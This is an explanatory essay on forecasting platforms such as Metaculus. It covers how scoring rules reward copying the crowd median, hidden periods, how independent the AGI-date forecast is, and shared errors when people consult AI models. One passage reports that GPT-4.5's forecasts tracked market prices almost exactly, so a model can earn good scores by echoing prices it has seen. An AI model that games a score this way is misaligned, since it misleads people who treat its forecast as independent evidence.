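### What a copier earns

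Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Baseline score compares this with a forecast of 50%. The Relative score compares it with the median of the other forecasts, so it works like the subtraction that Stafforini mentions. Since late 2023, Metaculus has been replacing the Relative score with the Peer score, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's.

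Suppose five people forecast 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and a sixth copies the median of 60%. If the answer is yes, the copier's log score is ln 0.6, or −0.511, and the other five average −0.540. The difference of 0.029 gives the copier a Peer score of +2.9. If the answer is no, the copier's log score is ln 0.4, or −0.916, and the others average −0.987, which gives the copier a Peer score of +7.0.

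| Score | Copier's result if yes | Copier's result if no | Average if yes is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peer | +2.9 | +7.0 | +4.6 |
| Baseline | +26 | −32 | +2.9 |

The copier gains Peer points either way because, under the log score, a confident mistake loses more points than a confident success gains, and the middle of the crowd avoids the worst mistakes. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so these points come from the people who supplied the median. Copying can also lose points. If three people say 60% and two say 90%, someone who copies the 60% median gets −16 if the answer is yes and +55 if it is no.

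Copying still paid even under the Relative score. Tournaments that used it divided the prize money in proportion to each person's "take", which was e raised to the power of their total score, multiplied by their coverage (the share of the time that they had a forecast standing). Someone who copied the Community Prediction the whole time would have scored 0 and had a take of 1. According to Metaculus, most forecasters had negative Relative scores because the Community Prediction is so hard to beat, so their takes would have been below 1 and they would have finished behind the copier.

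Metaculus replaced the Relative score partly because many forecasters found those negative scores demoralizing. When a reader pointed out that anyone could collect points under the newer Baseline score by copying, Metaculus agreed that this would earn a high score, said that hidden periods reduced the problem, and promised to watch for it. Its staff were considering an accuracy measure that left out forecasts at or near the Community Prediction. That would also leave out people who had reached the same number independently, and a copier could get around it by forecasting just outside the excluded range.

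### Hidden periods and spot scores

Forecasters can't copy the crowd forecast while it is hidden. Metaculus says it hides the forecast to avoid giving too much weight to the very first predictions, which could bias later ones. In 2023 the hidden period lasted two to three days by default and several weeks on some tournament questions. The current FAQ says only that it lasts "for a while".

Under an older rule, Metaculus hid the Community Prediction until ten different people had forecast. Before that, it revealed the prediction after ten forecasts, even if one person had made them all. Waiting for a set number of people guarantees that at least that many forecast without seeing the median, whereas a fixed period may end after only two or three people have forecast on an obscure question.

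A short hidden period barely affects a copier's score. Metaculus averages scores over a question's lifetime and counts the time before someone's first forecast as zero. On a 100-day question with a three-day hidden period, a copier who arrives at the reveal keeps 97% of the points. Forecasters who expect to do worse than average without seeing the crowd can even do better by waiting, because forecasting early would lower their scores.

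Metaculus has two stronger tools:

- **Hidden-period coverage weights** make the hidden period count for a fixed share of a question's coverage, such as 50% or even 100%, however short it is. At 50%, someone who waits for the reveal can't get more than half of the possible coverage. Under the old prize formula, that would have halved a copier's take. The formula that Metaculus introduced for tournaments in March 2024 adds up Peer scores and has no separate term for coverage.
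- **Spot scores** count only the forecast standing at one moment, which is normally when the Community Prediction appears. A copier who waits until then has no forecast to score.

Spot scores are the more direct solution because they reward the forecast that a platform needs for independent information. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, for example, which Metaculus runs with the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranked people for a $10,000 prize pool on a single snapshot of their forecasts on January 17. A snapshot like this prevents copying only if the crowd forecast stays hidden until then. Otherwise, people can submit the median a minute before the deadline.

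### What hiding costs

While the crowd forecast is hidden, forecasters take longer to notice their mistakes. The forecaster who had missed the launch license found out because the crowd was 20 points higher. Without seeing that gap, they might have stayed at 25% for days. People who misread a question have the same problem, although they can still learn of their mistake from the comments.

Hiding the crowd forecast also makes the public wait for it. A three-day hidden period takes up 3% of a 100-day question but 43% of a week-long one, and people often want a forecast most when news is moving quickly. Metaculus has accepted this delay in some competitions. When it launched its Quarterly Cup, a tournament of quick questions about current events, it gave many of these questions longer hidden periods to help identify exceptional forecasters.

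Spot scores give people no reason to update their forecasts after the reveal. Metaculus says it averages scores over time because this encourages updates and keeps its public forecasts current. A platform could use both, with a spot score for judgment and a time-averaged score for keeping up with the news.

Estimize's permanent rule avoids some of these problems. Newcomers keep adding independent estimates long after a question opens, and everyone can see the crowd forecast and correct their mistakes as soon as they have made their own. A platform could adopt this rule and still show the crowd forecast to readers who don't intend to forecast, though some forecasters would sign out to see it first.

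Others would enter a throwaway number to unlock the display. Under time-averaged scoring, this would barely affect their score, because a forecast that stands for one minute of a 100-day question makes up only 1/144,000 of it. To discourage this, the platform could score each person's first forecast separately, relative to what others believed at the time. It could also publish the average of those first forecasts next to the usual crowd forecast, so readers could see how far people moved after looking.

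## How much independent information an aggregate AI forecast contains

One of the most quoted forecasts about AI comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Forecasters predict when somebody will announce a single AI system that can do several hard tasks, such as passing a two-hour Turing test against questioners who are trying to expose it. In a Metaculus listing captured between late July and late October 2026, about 1,900 people had made forecasts, and the crowd forecast was 8 November 2030.

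Earlier copies of the page show how far the date has moved.

| Date of the copy | Crowd forecast | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 1,437 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | | about 1,800 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | about 1,800 |
| July to October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |

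Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI, saved the two copies from early 2026. In about two months, the crowd's forecast date moved 21 months earlier. Over the following year it moved back by three years, to a later date, and then it moved 29 months earlier.

### Why this question is easy to copy

The question has been open since August 2020. A three-day hidden period would be about 0.1% of that time, so nearly all of the 1,900 forecasters could see the crowd's date before entering their own.

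Nobody has been penalized for copying either, because forecasters can't learn how accurate they were until the question resolves. It closes in December 2199 unless somebody builds the system first. By contrast, the 755 forecasters on another question in the same listing will soon find out whether the crowd was worth following. That question is about the highest score any AI will reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

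The distant closing date also weakens Metaculus's default rule of withdrawing stale forecasts after 10% of a question's lifetime, because 10% of this question's lifetime is about 18 years.

### Copying and shared reading

People who make forecasts about AI probably also read many of the same things: announcements of new models, a few benchmark charts, and a few well-known reports on timelines.

Suppose each forecaster's error has a shared part, which comes from one such report and has a standard deviation of four years, and a private part with a standard deviation of six years. The average of ten forecasters has a standard error of 4.4 years, and the average of 1,900 has a standard error of 4.0 years. The correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.31, so the effective number of forecasters can't rise much above three. Nobody in this example has seen anyone else's forecast, so hiding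 the crowd forecast would not reduce the error that comes from the report.

Large shifts in a crowd forecast suggest that its members share information or influence one another. Metaculus has a separate question about "weakly general" AI, which has easier criteria. In 2023, The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that the crowd expected such a system in January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier. Private errors mostly cancel out in a large crowd, so they are unlikely to explain a shift of almost 17 years. Many of the recent forecasters probably responded to the same thing, which could have been news about AI, the crowd's own changing forecast, or both.

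### What a reader can check

The forecast at the reveal, when the hidden period ends, is the last one made before forecasters could copy the crowd's forecast from the page. Suppose a yes-or-no question stood at 30% with 25 forecasters at the reveal, and it still stands at 30% with 400. The other 375 people may have confirmed the first estimate or just repeated it, so a cautious reader would count on 25 independent views at most. This check works best on recent questions. On the general AI question, the reveal was in 2020, and too much has happened since for the first forecast to be much use.

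It also matters how many people have forecast or updated recently. If all 1,900 forecasts on the general AI question are still standing, the newest 60 or so have half the total weight. A few dozen people can therefore move the date a long way while the number of forecasters barely changes. That number rose by 62 between the copies from December 2024 and February 2025. If no existing forecaster updated during that time, those 62 had slightly more than half the weight and could have caused most of the 21-month shift.

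The spread is harder to interpret for dates than for yes-or-no questions. Metaculus averages its members' probability curves, giving recent ones more weight, and reports the quartiles of the combined curve. That curve puts a 50% chance on dates between March 2028 and October 2036. A similar range could result if half of the forecasters were nearly certain of 2028 and the other half of 2036, or if all 1,900 had submitted the same broad curve. The range has narrowed from almost 16 years in December 2024 to eight and a half. Better evidence could have caused this, but so could copying or the fact that some of the earliest dates have passed.

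The reasons people give can be more informative. The general AI question has about 670 comments, but ten comments that rely on the same essay provide little more information than one. A reader can look for forecasters who reached similar dates from different evidence, such as benchmark trends and chip supply.

Comments can also show whether people are answering the same question. According to The Decoder, a weakly general AI must be able to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, among other things. Someone who expects very capable AI soon, but doubts that anyone will bother to run this test, should give a late date. Other forecasters may ignore the test and give the date when they expect AI to be generally capable. The crowd forecast mixes the two kinds of answer, and readers can easily mistake it for a forecast of capability alone.

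### Comparing forecasts collected separately

The last check is whether the crowd agrees with forecasts that someone else collected from other people. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the 169 participants as domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was related to long-term forecasts.

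Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams, initially with people from their own group and later in mixed teams, and could revise their forecasts. This order preserved their independent estimates and made it possible to see how those estimates changed over months of debate.

AI experts and superforecasters converged surprisingly little during the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. This persistent gap is good evidence against herding between the groups. It also means that at least one group was far from the right probability, so averaging the two forecasts doesn't just cancel out small errors.

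Making their first forecasts alone didn't protect the participants from shared errors. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. A reader in 2022 could have taken the groups' agreement that this was unlikely as confirmation, but both had probably relied on much of the same evidence about slow progress.

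The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed several hundred people at regular intervals since 2025, including computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and superforecasters. Panel members answer individually, without debating in teams, and explain their forecasts. The medians of the expert groups have mostly been close together, but people within each group disagree widely, which makes heavy copying unlikely. However, the institute publishes results as it goes, so members can see the panel's earlier forecasts before they answer a new survey.

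Forecasts from different sources count as separate evidence only if the people who made them formed their views separately. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* calls the company's question about general AI one of its most cited, and Longterm Wiki lists four of its own pages that cite the question. Suppose the experts in a survey have seen the Metaculus date, a report cites the survey and Metaculus, and Metaculus forecasters then read the report. If 2031 appears in all three, a reader may have found one opinion three times. Before counting the sources, it is worth tracing each number back to the people who gave it and checking when they answered and what they had already seen. A report that collected no forecasts of its own shouldn't count as a separate source, though its arguments may be useful.

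### The record on resolved questions

Crowds have a good record overall. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the abstract of a PNAS study of about a million resolved questions and contracts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). The study found that the forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. *The knowability of the future*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, adds that forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when little information was available.

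Calibration is weak evidence of how much independent information a crowd has. About 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve no, so someone who gave every question a 30% chance of resolving yes would be well calibrated without knowing anything about any of them, and so would a thousand people who copied that person.

The overall result also hides errors on particular topics. Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew news report on the study, says that the crowds overestimated the chances of events in technology, international relations and military conflict, and underestimated them in elections. The overestimates in technology don't mean that every AI forecast needs lowering, because the persuasion tournament's participants made the opposite error about AI and mathematics, and "technology" covers far more than AI.

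Smaller samples from Metaculus are no more consistent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the crowd's probabilities were on average 25 percentage points too high on 16 technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 8 points too low on eight that resolved afterwards. Samples this small can't establish a trend, but they also don't support a fixed correction. Metaculus's 2023 analysis of its AI questions found that the crowd did better than chance, but few AI questions had resolved by then.

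None of these results tests a forecast like the one for general AI. Forecasters can use the current situation as a guide when a question resolves next month, but the date of general AI depends on years of developments that nobody has seen yet. A good record on short-term questions is therefore only weak evidence about forecasts of that date.

### When forecasters consult the same AI models

AI models may become a new source of shared error because they now forecast well enough to be worth consulting. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is also open to people. Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default, but it can't exclude their influence on human forecasters. People who use different forecasting services may also get similar opinions. *The AI Superforecasters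 Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that these services are usually built on a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude, with extra software that guides its research.

A good model can improve every individual forecast and still make the crowd's average less accurate. Suppose 100 people each have errors of about 15 points, with an error correlation of 0.1. Their average has an error of about 5.0 points. Then they all consult the same model, whose errors are about 10 points and unrelated to theirs, and move halfway towards its answer. Each person's error falls from 15 points to 9.0, but the error of their average rises to 5.6 because every forecast now includes half of the model's error. If people kept to their own estimates and the platform added the model's forecast once, with about 20% of the weight, the error of the combined forecast would be 4.4 points.

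To measure how similar AI models' forecasting errors are, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, without letting them search for news. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, from the probability. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At face value, a correlation of 0.77 makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones.

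That figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because all three errors on a question are measured against the same outcome. Two people who know nothing and guess independently would have errors with a correlation of 0.86 if their guesses averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points and half of the questions resolved yes. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but this comparison is fair only if the human figures were calculated in the same way. Calculating the correlation between the errors of individual Metaculus members on the same 568 questions would be more informative.

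Spiro also looked for the models' influence on people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The study compared each question's last crowd forecast before November 2022 with its first after January 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but both the crowd's movements and the models' answers also tended towards the truth. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 0.5 points towards the models' answer for every 20 points between that answer and the crowd's earlier forecast. The uncertainty range was about −0.5 to +1.5 points, so the result is compatible with no influence or a modest one.

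This result is even weaker evidence about forecasters today. The three models came out after the second crowd forecast, so nobody could have consulted them. At most, people could have used an early version of ChatGPT that gave similar answers. The models were also much less accurate than the crowd, with average squared errors of 0.161 to 0.183 against the crowd's 0.084, so good forecasters had little reason to follow them, though they have more reason to follow AI forecasts now.

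AI forecasters can also copy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with market prices on the same events. A model that repeats a market price it has seen may get an excellent score, but averaging its forecast with the market's counts the market twice.

Metaculus has tested whether large numbers of bots help. Its FutureEval tournaments compare teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, using the median of each team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the ten best bots, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio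 of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability, so −12.08 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. If the professionals said 70%, the bots would have said 62%.

Adding 264 bots therefore made the team much worse. The simplest explanation is that most of them were weaker forecasters and outweighed the best ten in the combined forecast. Correlated errors alone can't explain the decline, because if all the bots were equally accurate, extra ones with highly correlated errors would add almost nothing but do no harm. To measure the effect of correlation, Metaculus would have to compare teams of the same size and average individual accuracy, some made up of bots that use the same model and others of bots that use different models.
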